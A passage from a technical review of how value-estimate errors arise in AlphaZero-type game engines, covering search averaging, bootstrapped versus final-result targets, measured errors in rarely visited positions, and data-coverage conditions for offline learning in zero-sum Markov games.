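Here N(s) is the number of visits to the position, N(s, a) is the number of those visits that took move a, and C controls how widely the search explores. Q(s, a) is the average of the value estimates collected below that move (Trudeau and Bowling, 2023, *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*). It starts at 0 for a move that the search has not tried.

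Take a position after 100 visits, with C = 1:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value Q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.39 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The next visit goes to B, even though A has the higher average. If the averages for A and B stayed the same, the search would not try C until about visit 530, so a search of 100 visits would never evaluate the position after C.

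### Where estimates re-enter

Value estimates still affect training, because the search averages them to compare moves. Those averages determine how often the search visits each move, and the visit counts become the policy target π. A wrong value for a position that never occurs in a game can therefore change what the network learns to play. Trudeau and Bowling point out that search improves the policy only if the value estimates inside the tree are accurate enough.

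The visits also decide which games the program plays next, and therefore which positions get results. Suppose the network overestimates Black's chances in some kind of position. If Black can force such a position, Black will play into it and lose, and the results will lower the estimate. If White has to cooperate, the position may never arise, because White uses the same network and avoids positions that look lost for White. An outside opponent who doesn't share the estimate has no reason to avoid these positions.

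Some final results depend on estimates. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) describes a training run in which the program played 20% of its games to the end. In the other 80%, it resigned once the network's expected score for a player fell to 5% or less. A resigned game was stored as a loss for that player, whether or not the position was really lost.

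Resignation can keep an underestimate in place, within limits. Ignoring draws, suppose a player would really win 20% of games from some position, but the network estimates 4%. The player resigns in the 80% of games where resignation is allowed and wins 20% of the rest, so the average recorded score is 0.2 × 20% = 4%, the same as the network's estimate. If the real chance were 30%, the recorded average would be 6%. Training on those results would push the estimate past the 5% resignation threshold, the player would stop resigning, and the recorded average would rise to 30%. With these settings, resignation can hide a real winning chance of up to 25%, but it cannot make a winning position look lost for long if the program keeps reaching it.

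### The offline failure, ingredient by ingredient

The failures in offline learning combined a fixed dataset, targets containing estimates, maximisation over untried actions and states absent from the data. An engine of the AlphaZero type meets these conditions to different degrees during and after training:

| Ingredient | While the engine trains | Once the network is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | No, new games keep arriving | In effect yes, since new games change nothing |
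| Targets containing estimates | Mostly no | No training targets, but search averages estimates |
| Maximisation over untried actions | Partly, and play tests some of the choices | Partly, with no lasting correction |
| States never trained on | Yes, especially inside the search tree | Yes, and an opponent can seek them out |

McGrath and colleagues' program trained on its latest million positions and updated the network used for self-play every 1,000 training steps. If the program overestimates a move and often plays it, the resulting losses therefore soon appear in the training data. The passive agents in the paired experiments lacked this feedback.

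A fixed dataset is not always harmful. For *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) trained chess networks on games from an older self-play run. Their largest network learned from 500 million games of roughly 200 positions each. Initial experiments showed no loss of quality from the fixed dataset, and none of the training runs overfitted.

This network then chose moves in two ways, without a deeper search. One version played the move that the policy head gave the highest probability. The other evaluated the position after every legal move and played the move that led to the best value. The second version maximises over estimates for moves that the recorded players may never have tried, so it resembles the agents that failed in offline learning. It still played slightly better, with a rating of 2385 against 2347, and solved 97.6% of a set of chess puzzles against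 93.5%. AlphaZero's own network showed a larger difference in the same direction, with ratings of 1853 against 1620.

This contrasts with the copied Atari agent of Ostrovski and colleagues, which collapsed even when it learned from actual returns. Training on final results therefore doesn't by itself explain the chess network's success. One likely reason is that a chess network evaluates positions, and the position after an untried move often resembles positions from other games. A network with a separate output for each action may have almost no data for some actions. The chess data was also vast and came from strong play. But the tests used rating games against an ordinary opponent and ordinary puzzles, and neither searched for the positions that the network evaluated least accurately.

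The training target z is the game's final result, so a high estimate in one position doesn't directly raise the target for the position before it. This breaks the loop in which estimates and targets raise each other. After training, each search still carries estimates back to the current position, but the weights no longer change, so errors cannot build up from one game to the next.

The search favours moves with high average evaluations, so some overestimates still influence its choice. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging the evaluations below a move reduces this effect because their errors tend to cancel. A traditional minimax search passes the largest errors back to the current position.

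The argument depends on the errors being independent. Suppose the search evaluates 100 positions below a move, each with an independent error of typical size 0.2. The average is typically off by only 0.02. But if all 100 positions contain the same misjudged group of stones and each value is 0.9 too high, the average is also 0.9 too high. More visits help in the second case only if they reach positions where the network evaluates the group correctly or the game is over.

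**Unfamiliar states.** Even during training, the search evaluates many positions that never occur in a game. If play does reach one of them, the next network can learn from that game's result, but this correction ends when training stops. KataGo's official networks are an extreme example. According to *Extra Networks*, a page on KataGo's training site, they "start to behave nonsensically" on boards with sides more than 30 points long, much larger than the usual 19 × 19. A network specially trained for large boards almost always beats them at those sizes.

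In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained an AlphaZero agent on an 8 × 8 grid maze with gaps in two walls, then moved the gaps without retraining the network. The network still gave high values to positions in front of a gap that had been closed. Walking into the wall carries no penalty and leaves the agent in place, so only the discount factor lowers the estimate during search. With γ = 0.95, for example, a search path that hits the wall ten times before using the network's estimate still keeps about 60% of it.

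With unlimited search, the agent would eventually find the new route. To help it do so sooner, Tamassia and Böhmer made the search follow its highest estimates more closely, which produces deeper lines. They also kept the search tree from one move to the next and blocked lines that returned to an earlier state. Each change alone helped only modestly, but together they made the agent nearly optimal even with little search. A maze has no opponent, and these mazes are tiny, so the remedy may not carry over to Go. The experiment shows that a search using a perfect model of the current rules can still spend most of its effort on a route that looks good only according to outdated values.

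### Engines that mix estimates into their targets

Final results are scarce and noisy, which makes estimates attractive as targets. A game of 200 moves supplies 200 positions but only one result, and a single late blunder can reverse the target for all of them. In Trudeau and Bowling's experiments with 9 × 9 Go, standard AlphaZero finished only about 75 games between training updates.

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine based on AlphaZero. In *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, Cyanogenoid (2018), a member of its development team, proposed that future training fit the value head partly to q, the average value from the search. A search of 800 visits combines many of the network's predictions, so q should usually be better than the network's first estimate. Cyanogenoid recommended averaging q with z, the game's final result, partly to prevent a feedback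 loop that drives q to nonsensical values.

The blend helps because it keeps errors from building up over repeated rounds of training. Suppose the network's values are too high by b, and each search adds an error of 0.02 without reaching the end of any game. If the network trains on q alone, its error becomes b + 0.02 after each round. Fifty rounds add 1.0, half the distance between a certain loss and a certain win. With an equal blend of q and z, the error becomes half of b + 0.02 after each round, because the game results are right on average. Over many rounds, it approaches 0.02.

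Other programs use estimates to different extents:

- KataGo's main value output learns from the final result. The network also has extra outputs for short-term value targets, which come from the search's evaluations over the next several moves. These contain estimates, and they can influence the main output indirectly because all the outputs share most of the network.
- MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, plans with a model of the game that it has learned. Trudeau and Bowling describe a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which returns to old positions, searches them again with the latest network, and trains on the new policy and value targets. Here the value target can change although nobody has played a new game.
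- The agent in Tamassia and Böhmer's mazes learned from n-step returns, which add up the next few rewards and then use an estimate for the rest.
- Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers evaluated a whole family of value targets for AlphaZero, including one that follows the search's preferred moves and takes the value at the end of that line.

The description "trained on final results" is therefore accurate for AlphaZero, except for resigned games, and for KataGo's main value output, but not for every engine that uses self-play and search.

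### A direct test of bootstrapping in games

If estimates in the training targets were the main danger, an engine trained only on estimates should do badly. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, built such an engine and compared it with AlphaZero in games whose right answers they could look up.

Their method, approximate value iteration, has a value network but no policy network, and uses no tree search during training. For each position, it evaluates the positions after all the legal moves and sets:

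target(s) = maxₐ [r(s, a) − γ · V(s′)]

The minus sign appears because V(s′) is the value for the opponent, who moves next. If three moves lead to positions worth −0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 to the opponent, the target is 0.2. If one of the moves wins immediately, the target is 1. The program then plays the move with the highest estimated value, or a random legal move 30% of the time, and trains the network on the latest million targets.

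The method has all three parts of the deadly triad, since it learns the value of best play from games full of random moves. In the main experiments, the network's output had no upper limit, so nothing in its design stopped the values from growing indefinitely.

Most of the evidence comes from Connect Four and 7 × 7 Hex, in which each player tries to link two opposite sides of the board. Exact solvers exist for both games. Boige and colleagues trained value iteration 20 times on each game, and AlphaZero five times at each of five search budgets, from 32 to 512 visits per move. Both methods used the same number of training positions and updates, and their networks had the same main body.

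The values learned by bootstrapping were more accurate in both games, even compared with AlphaZero at 512 visits, and the gap grew during training. None of the 20 runs diverged in either game. The final programs also played each other, with AlphaZero searching 512 visits and value iteration looking only one move ahead. A win counted as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1.

| | Connect Four | Hex (7 × 7) |
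|---|---|---|
| Average score of value iteration | −0.09 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.09 |
| Positions it evaluated per move | at most 7 | at most 49 |

Value iteration was slightly weaker in Connect Four and clearly stronger in Hex. Hex has no draws, so value iteration's score there is its win rate, about 69%.

Boige and colleagues ran a test they call cross-inference to separate the quality of the values from the way each program chose its moves. They kept AlphaZero's policy network and search but replaced its values with those from value iteration. In both games, the combined program made fewer result-changing mistakes against the perfect solver at every search budget. In Connect Four, the new values were also better than AlphaZero's when a plain minimax search used them without a policy network.

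They added synthetic games, randomly generated trees whose construction fixes the correct value of every position. Value iteration had lower value error than AlphaZero in deep, balanced and wide trees. Its advantage in choosing moves was smaller in the deep, narrow trees, where AlphaZero's search could make up for inaccurate values.

In Othello and 9 × 9 Go, which are too large for a practical exact solver, the opponent was MiniZero, a published AlphaZero program that used 200 search visits per move. Five training runs of value iteration were stable in each game. The resulting programs looked one move ahead and lost to MiniZero more often than they won. But when MiniZero used their values in its search, it became stronger in both games.

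### What the accuracy result depends on

Part of the difference in accuracy may come from what each target measures. A final result from self-play reflects the players' mistakes. Suppose perfect play wins a certain position, but noisy self-play wins 80% of the games from it and loses the rest. The average result is then 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, whereas the solver's value is 1. An AlphaZero network that fits its data perfectly would therefore differ from the solver's value by 0.4. Value iteration is meant to approximate the value under best play, which is what the solver computes.

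The test positions could also have favored value iteration, because the main Connect Four set and the Hex set came from random play and value iteration's own games contained many random moves. In Connect Four, though, value iteration was better or competitive at every stage of the game and level of difficulty. An independently written AlphaZero program performed comparably to Boige and colleagues' strongest version, which makes a faulty baseline less likely.

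Value iteration collected new games throughout, so its stability is little evidence about bootstrapping on a fixed dataset. Layer normalisation may also have contributed to the stability. The networks for Connect Four, Hex and the synthetic games used it, and it restrained the growth of Q-values in Yue and colleagues' tests. In the synthetic games, Boige and colleagues found that too many updates on each batch of new data harmed stability, so they made fewer. They did not test chess or full-size Go.

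Even so, the result shows that combining bootstrapping, maximisation and a neural network doesn't inevitably produce runaway values in games, and that training on final results doesn't guarantee a more accurate value function. The type of training target alone therefore cannot explain KataGo's mistakes.

### Why errors might cancel between players

Boige and colleagues suggest that taking turns may keep the values stable. With a single agent, choosing the highest estimate at every step pushes the values up. In a two-player game, each player's choice of the highest estimate makes the position look better for that player, so passing values back through alternate moves might cancel much of the bias.

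Let m be the average overestimate that one maximum adds, and b the bias already present in the next position, seen from the side of the player to move there. With γ = 1, one backup gives:

- single agent: new b = b + m
- two players: new b = m − b

For m = 0.1 and a correct value at the end of the game:

| Backups from the end | Single agent | Two players |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 |
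| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0 |

The two-player bias never exceeds m. In the earlier example with ten equally good actions and γ = 0.99, the single-agent bias levelled off at about 152, but with two players the change of sign makes it settle at about 0.77.

Boige and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and do not test it. Their experiments show that the values stayed stable, but not that cancellation was the reason. A more direct test would use the solvers to check whether the errors tend to favour the player about to move.

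The cancellation also requires both players' choices to add about the same bias. Suppose Black usually has many moves that look equally good, which adds a bias of 0.1 per move in Black's favour, while White has few options, which adds only 0.04 per move in White's favour. Each pair of moves then adds 0.06 in Black's favour, and after ten pairs Black's position looks 0.6 too good. If White's replies are all forced, they add no bias to offset Black's, and the error grows by the full 0.1 per pair.

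Taking turns does not remove an error that always favours the same colour, either. Suppose the network treats a doomed black ring as safe and overestimates Black's result by 0.9 in every position that contains it. When White is to move, White's value is 0.9 too low, and when Black is to move, Black's value is 0.9 too high. The error changes sign with each ply only because values are given from the point of view of the player to move. Every backup among these positions therefore passes on the same error in Black's favour.

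## Measured value errors in rarely visited positions

If missing data causes value errors, an engine's estimates should be less accurate in positions that its training games seldom reached. To check this, researchers need to know how often each position occurred in training and what its true value is, both of which they can find out in small solved games.

### AlphaZero on every tic-tac-toe position

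In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on 500,000 games of tic-tac-toe, with 25 search visits per move. The program soon drew consistently against a perfect opponent, which is the correct result when both sides play well.

They then compared the value head's output with the true value of every legal position. Values run from −1 to 1, so the squared error can range from 0 to 4. In a won or lost position, an error above 1 means that the network gave the losing player the better chance of winning. An error above 3.5 means that it predicted the wrong result with near certainty, for example by giving a won position a value below −0.87. The network made errors of both sizes, and the largest were in positions that training had rarely or never visited. In some positions, the policy head selected the winning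 move while the value head predicted a loss.

The average generalisation error was 1.44. Predicting a draw for every position would give an average error of at most 1. Where AlphaZero lacked data, its estimates were therefore less accurate than this constant prediction, and they had not defaulted to values near a draw.

The program could still play perfectly because tic-tac-toe games are short enough that even a small search often reaches the end. A perfect opponent also avoids the blunders that lead to most of the unfamiliar positions. In the dissertation *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023), which repeats the experiment, the policy network played considerably worse without search.

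### Disagreement between policy and value

In large games the true values are unknown, so it would help to detect errors from the network's own outputs. Grupen and colleagues turn the value head into a second policy by looking one move ahead:

πᵥ(a|s) = exp(v(sₐ)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b))

Here sₐ is the position after move a, and v is its estimated value for the player who made the move. They then measure how far the search policy π departs from πᵥ with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

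disagreement = Σₐ π(a|s) · log[π(a|s) / πᵥ(a|s)]

Suppose a player has one winning move and one losing move, and the search puts all its visits on the winning one. If the value head correctly assigns them 1 and −1, πᵥ gives the winning move a probability of 0.88 and the disagreement is 0.13. If the value head reverses these values, the probability is 0.12 and the disagreement is 2.13. But if both moves win and the search puts all its visits on one of them, the disagreement is 0.69 even though both heads are correct.

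A further experiment shows that disagreement between policy and value is a poor guide to value error. Grupen and colleagues trained another AlphaZero on games that began from random legal positions, so it visited every position many times. Its policy and value disagreed more than ordinary AlphaZero's, yet it made no value errors above 3, whereas ordinary AlphaZero made them in about 4% of positions.

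The same experiment is the best evidence in this study that missing data caused the value errors. The network fit these positions once the games included them, even though the network and the loss were unchanged. The method does not scale to large games, which have far too many positions to visit. KataGo's later training data applies the same idea to only one type of position, cyclic positions.

VISA-VIS, the remedy Grupen and colleagues propose, changes training in two ways. The program sometimes picks its move from πᵥ instead of the search. It also makes rotated, mirrored and colour-swapped copies of each position, and stores the copy whose estimated value differs most from the original's. In tic-tac-toe, VISA-VIS halved the disagreement, cut the share of positions with errors above 3 to 0.6%, and lowered the average generalisation error from 1.44 to 0.64.

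Some of that gain probably comes from wider coverage. Because values lie between −1 and 1, πᵥ can make the best move at most 7.4 times as likely as the worst, so the program often plays bad moves and learns what follows them.

In two larger games, the researchers searched for errors by making a trained AlphaZero play the move that its search rated lowest. Across 100,000 games, they collected every endgame position with a value error above 1, then tested VISA-VIS on the same positions.

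| Game | Positions found | AlphaZero's average error | VISA-VIS's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe on a 4 × 4 board | 10,241 | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| Connect Four | 52,768 | 2.36 | 1.29 |

This comparison overstates how much the remedy helps, because the set includes only positions that AlphaZero misjudged, and almost any other network would do better on them. Still, three separately trained AlphaZero networks misjudged the 4 × 4 positions, so those errors were not specific to one training run.

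### Rare positions that are easy to solve

Rare positions might also be harder to evaluate, which would produce the same pattern even if the amount of training data had no effect. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that rare positions were easier to evaluate in Connect Four. They ranked positions from most to least common in self-play, and the frequency of the position at rank n was roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. At α = 1, the most common position occurs 10,000 times as often as the one at rank 10,000.

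The value error, measured against an exact solver, tended to be larger in rarer, higher-ranked positions. The time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank, because rarer positions mostly come later in the game and have fewer continuations. Larger networks were more accurate overall, but the trend remained. The networks were therefore least accurate on the positions that were quickest to solve, which makes difficulty an unlikely explanation for the error if solving time is a fair measure of difficulty.

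Their results for Oware, a board game about sowing and capturing seeds, are less regular. The value error, measured against self-play results, jumped by up to a factor of ten at the rank where endgame positions begin to dominate. The largest networks avoided the jump but became less accurate on common openings than they had been earlier in training. The analysis excludes positions that occurred only once, although these make up most of the positions in training.

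### Starting self-play from stored positions

Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, is a scalable way to change which positions training covers. It keeps an archive of positions. Each self-play game starts from the normal opening position with a fixed probability, and otherwise from a position drawn at random from the archive. Play and training then continue as in AlphaZero.

In two versions, the archive stores positions from earlier games. In the other two, it stores positions from the search tree, so the network can learn results for positions that the search evaluates but games may never reach. For each source, one version keeps only recent positions and the other draws on the whole history of training.

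To compare value errors, Trudeau and Bowling played 500 games from the normal start with the final networks. They recorded the squared difference between each estimate and the result of the game:

| Program | Connect Four, visited | Connect Four, searched | 9 × 9 Go, visited | 9 × 9 Go, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 0.196 | 0.161 | 0.293 | 0.244 |
| Game positions, whole history | 0.161 | 0.136 | 0.227 | 0.179 |
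| Game positions, recent | 0.164 | 0.116 | 0.223 | 0.166 |
| Search positions, whole history | 0.170 | 0.127 | 0.214 | 0.165 |
| Search positions, recent | 0.151 | 0.108 | 0.241 | 0.172 |

Every version of Go-Exploit had a lower loss than AlphaZero in every column. In 9 × 9 Go, the final versions won between 64% and 67% of their games against AlphaZero.

The loss is lower for searched positions than for visited ones, even though the search reaches many positions that never occur in play. This is because Trudeau and Bowling obtained the game results differently for the two groups. They took the visited positions and their results from games with deliberate randomness in the choice of moves, but played each searched position to the end without that randomness.

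Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.6, and random play wins 80% of games from there and loses the rest. The average squared-error loss is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 1.6² = 0.64. If play without randomness always wins, the same estimate has a loss of 0.4² = 0.16. The table therefore doesn't support comparisons between visited and searched positions. It supports only rough comparisons between programs, because each program's loss comes from its own games and the results are not solved values.

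Go-Exploit increases the number of independent game results as well as changing coverage. Games that start halfway through are shorter, so more of them fit into the same amount of training. Between updates, Go-Exploit finished more than 323 games of Connect Four to AlphaZero's 147, and more than 147 games of 9 × 9 Go to AlphaZero's 75. The additional results would make the value head more accurate even if the range of positions stayed the same.

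The visited columns suggest that this matters. They contain positions from games that begin at the normal start, the only games AlphaZero trains on. If coverage were the whole explanation, AlphaZero should do well on these positions, but its loss is still the highest. In seven of the eight comparisons, Go-Exploit's percentage improvement is larger on searched positions, as expected if wider coverage helps. But random play inflates the loss less on searched positions, so an equal gain in accuracy also looks larger as a percentage. A cleaner experiment would fix the number of finished games and vary only where they start.

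### Chess and Go endgames with known answers

Chess has tablebases, which list the exact result of every position with up to seven pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, used them to test Leela Chess Zero on three- and four-piece endgames. They counted a mistake whenever its move turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Haque's thesis of the same title (2021) gives the full counts for a strong network:

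| Endgame | Positions tested | Mistakes, network alone | With 400 visits | With 1,600 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |

Haque also grouped the positions by their distance from checkmate. The network alone made more mistakes at distances with few positions, even when mate was close. This fits the idea that scarce data causes errors, but Haque counted positions in a tablebase, not in the training data, and left the training count to future work. The pattern disappeared when the network was combined with a 400-visit search.

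These mistakes in choosing moves can come from either the policy head or the value head, but Haque traced some of them to the value head. In one five-piece position, the search chose a winning move for its first 36 visits, then switched to moves that only draw and did not return to a winning one until about visit 80,000. The policy head had preferred a winning move all along, but its influence fades as visits accumulate, so a long search depends mainly on the value estimates.

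Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, ran a similar test in Go. They used endgame puzzles in which most of the board is settled and the rest divides into small, separate battles that an exact solver can handle. KataGo played one set of these endgames against the solver from winning positions, with 500 search visits per move, and won 90.8% of them. On the 22 hardest puzzles, all composed so that White wins by half a point, the network alone found a correct move 58% of the time, and 100 visits raised this to 74%.

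The success rate first improved and then fell as the search limit rose towards 102,400 visits. In one puzzle with a single winning move, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, and after 25,600 visits nearly all further search went to a losing move. In another, it gave winning and losing moves similarly high estimates. Husna and Müller suggest that the network has not learned the relative values of moves in long corridors of territory. They did not measure how often such corridors occur in self-play.

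Some positions may be hard to evaluate no matter how common they are. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the player to move loses against best play. If any one of those heaps has one fewer object, the player to move wins. Nearly identical positions can therefore have opposite values, so a network that generalises from similar examples can easily be wrong. *Impartial Games* (2022) reports that Leela Chess Zero has difficulty with chess positions that have this property, such as those where a player would prefer not to move. In a position modelled on a variant of Nim, the policy head favoured the wrong move, although the value head identified the right one.

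A network can in principle represent such values exactly. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes one for two chess endgames, built with a separate row for each position. This network is effectively a lookup table, so it does not rely on generalisation.

### From small games to full-size Go

The tic-tac-toe result shows that an engine can play perfectly in ordinary tests and still be confidently wrong about positions it has not visited, but it gives little idea of how often this happens in Go. Tic-tac-toe has only a few thousand positions, and those still unvisited after 500,000 games are mostly ones that sensible play avoids. In Go, nearly every position after the opening is new, and KataGo evaluates most of them well, so a visit count of zero does not predict an error. It would be more useful to count training positions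 that require the same judgment, such as whether a ring of stones is alive, but researchers have to decide which positions those are.

Search also corrects more errors in a small game because it soon reaches the end, but even there it has limits. Tan and Motani (2022), in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, trained AlphaZero to make four in a row on a 7 × 7 board with the centre square blocked. The first player can force a win wherever the blocked square is. AlphaZero won as first player on the board it had trained on, but failed when the blocked square moved one step diagonally. Plain tree search without a network still won. On some layouts, AlphaZero failed even with extra search, but training with at least two positions of the blocked square helped it generalise. The experiment measured wins, not value estimates, so the policy head may be partly at fault.

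The average value error over all legal positions is a poor measure of risk and can overstate or understate it. The average includes many positions that no opponent could bring about against competent play, and it gives no extra weight to the few that an opponent would aim for.

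## What logged data must cover to find an equilibrium

A dataset of games between two good players may lack the positions that matter against a new opponent, because that opponent can steer the game away from the recorded positions. Theorists have worked out what recorded games must contain before any offline algorithm can find an equilibrium.

### Nash equilibrium and the duality gap

The theory uses zero-sum Markov games. In each state, both players choose an action, the first player gains a reward that the second player loses, and the game moves to a next state, possibly with some chance involved. Let V(μ, ν) be the first player's expected total reward when the first player follows strategy μ and the second follows ν. The pair (μ\*, ν\*) is a Nash equilibrium if, for all μ and ν:

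V(μ, ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*, ν\*) ≤ V(μ\*, ν)

Neither player can therefore gain by changing strategy while the other keeps theirs. A game may have several equilibria, but in a zero-sum game they all have the same value, V\*. When the players move at the same time, an equilibrium may require random choices, as in rock-paper-scissors. Turn-based games always have an equilibrium without random choices.

The duality gap measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium:

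gap(μ, ν) = max V(μ′, ν) − min V(μ, ν′)

The maximum over all first-player strategies μ′ is the most the first player can get against ν, and the minimum over all second-player strategies ν′ is the reward that μ guarantees. Since V\* lies between them, the gap is the exploitability of μ plus the exploitability of ν, and it is zero only at an equilibrium.

In the earlier small game, a Black who always plays left is exploitable by 5 points. A White who replies at random is exploitable by 1 point, because Black's best response is left, which earns 3 points on average, and the game's value is 2. The gap for this pair is therefore 6.

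### Three levels of coverage

Cui and Du (2022), in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, compare three conditions on the data. Let d(s, a, b; μ, ν) be the probability that players using μ and ν reach state s at a given step and choose actions a and b there. Let d(s, a, b; data) be the corresponding probability for the play that produced the dataset. The data covers a pair of strategies if this ratio is finite everywhere:

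d(s, a, b; μ, ν) / d(s, a, b; data)

The ratio is infinite if the two strategies can produce a situation that the data never contains. A large finite ratio means some situation is much rarer in the data than when these strategies are played.

| Condition | What the data must cover | Action pairs needed in a one-move game with 100 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium pair only | (μ\*, ν\*) | 1 |
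| Unilateral coverage | (μ\*, ν) for every ν, and (μ, ν\*) for every μ | 199 |
| Uniform coverage | Every state and every pair of actions | 10,000 |

The last column is for an equilibrium in which no player chooses at random. Unilateral coverage then means that the data include every entry in the equilibrium's row and column of the payoff table.

The unilateral concentrability coefficient C\* is the largest ratio over all the pairs in the second condition. C\* is 199 if the data is spread evenly over the 199 action pairs, but 10,000 if it is spread evenly over all 10,000, because most of the data then covers pairs outside the 199. When there are several equilibria, C\* is calculated for the one that gives the smallest value, so the data needs to cover the deviations from only one of them.

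In long games, unilateral coverage requires a lot of data, though far less than uniform coverage. If every position has ten legal moves and each player moves ten times, there are 10²⁰ possible lines of play. If one player follows a fixed equilibrium strategy and the other plays anything, there are 10¹⁰. Since either player can be the one who deviates, unilateral coverage requires about 2 × 10¹⁰ lines, compared with one for coverage of the equilibrium pair.

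In the small game's equilibrium, Black plays right and White gives the better reply to either move. Unilateral coverage requires the data to include both replies to right and the reply to left that beats Black. The data can omit only Black's 9-point win after left.

### Two games that the same data fits

A single agent can learn well from data that covers only one good policy if it is pessimistic about everything else. Cui and Du prove that for two players, covering only the equilibrium pair is not enough. Their proof uses two one-move games in which the first player picks a row to maximize the payoff and the second picks a column to minimize it.

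| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a₂ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1, the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁), with a value of 0.25. Switching to a₂ would lower the first player's payoff to 0, and switching to b₂ would raise the second player's loss to 0.5. In game 2, the equilibrium is (a₂, b₂), with a value of 0.75. Switching to a₁ would lower the first player's payoff to 0.5, and switching to b₁ would raise the second player's loss to 1.

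The dataset contains (a₁, b₁), (a₁, b₂) and (a₂, b₂) in equal proportions but never (a₂, b₁). It includes each game's equilibrium pair and all but one of the deviations from that pair. But the recorded payoffs are the same in both games, so no algorithm can determine which game produced them, however large the dataset is.

Suppose both players play each of their two actions with probability 1/2. In game 1, the second player's best reply to the first player's mixture is b₁, which holds the first player to 0.125. The first player's best reply to the second player's mixture earns 0.375. These payoffs are 0.125 below and above the game's value, so the gap is 0.25. In game 2, the corresponding payoffs are 0.625 and 0.875, also 0.125 below and above the value, so the gap is again 0.25.

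| Strategies | Gap in game 1 | Gap in game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ and b₁ | 0 | 0.75 |
| a₂ and b₂ | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half and half | 0.25 | 0.25 |

No other choice has a gap below 0.25 in both games. If the first player chooses a₁ with probability p, that player's exploitability is 0.25(1 − p) in game 1 and at least 0.25p in game 2, so the two add up to at least 0.25. The same is true of the second player, so the gaps in the two games add up to at least 0.5, and at least one of them is 0.25 or more.

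The result also holds for turn-based games, where the first player moves and the second replies. After a₁, the best reply is b₁, which gives a payoff of 0.25 in both games. After a₂, the second player can hold the payoff to 0 in game 1 but only to 0.75 in game 2. The first player should therefore choose a₁ in game 1 and a₂ in game 2, but data without the reply b₁ to a₂ does not show which choice is right. The unavoidable gap is slightly smaller, about 0.22, but more data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

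Cui and Du conclude that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough to guarantee learning. This is a worst-case result, meaning that in some games no algorithm can find an equilibrium if the data omit even one deviation, but this need not be true of every game.

### Pessimism for both players

Unilateral coverage is also sufficient. Cui and Du's algorithm, pessimistic Nash value iteration, keeps a low and a high estimate of every value and works backwards from the last step of the game:

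Q_low(s, a, b) = r + (average of V_low over recorded next states) − penalty

Q_high(s, a, b) = r + (average of V_high over recorded next states) + penalty

penalty = 4H · √(log(HSAB/δ) / N(s, a, b))

H is the number of steps in a game, S is the number of states, and A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players. N(s, a, b) is the number of times the players take actions a and b in state s in the data, or 1 if they never do, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. The algorithm also keeps both estimates within the range of rewards still possible, so a combination of state and actions absent from the data gets the lowest possible value in Q_low and the highest in Q_high.

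At each state, the algorithm solves the small game with payoffs Q_low and keeps the first player's strategy. It then solves the game with payoffs Q_high and keeps the second player's. Each estimate is pessimistic for the player whose strategy it determines, because the second player does worse when the value is high.

With plenty of data from the two-game example, the algorithm counts the missing payoff as 0 for the first player, who therefore plays a₁, and as 1 for the second, who therefore plays b₂. This gives a gap of 0.5 in both games, which is worse than mixing half and half. But the algorithm also returns a low value of 0.25 and a high value of 0.75. The gap is at most the difference between these values, so a user can see from the output that the data leaves a large uncertainty.

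The proof shows why unilateral coverage is needed. Let μ be the strategy that the algorithm gives the first player, and let ν_low be the opponent's strategy in the games with payoffs Q_low.

1. With high probability, V_low is no higher than the reward that μ guarantees.
2. The loss from playing μ instead of μ\* is at most twice the total penalty that would build up, on average, in games between μ\* and ν_low.

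For a single agent, the second step would involve only the good policy. Here it also involves ν_low, the opponent strategy that looks most damaging on the pessimistic estimates. Nobody can identify ν_low in advance, and replies missing from the data look especially damaging, so the penalties are sure to be small only if the data covers μ\* against every opponent.

With n recorded games, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap is at most:

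√(C\* · S · A · B · H⁵ / n)

A refined version of the algorithm reduces the H⁵ in the bound to H³ once n is at least C\*SABH⁴. In turn-based games, the refined bound also omits the factor AB and matches the best any algorithm can achieve. In every version, halving the gap requires four times as much data.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, removed most of the cost of having two sets of actions in simultaneous games. They study games with a discount factor γ and no fixed length. To reach a gap of about ε, their algorithm needs this many recorded steps:

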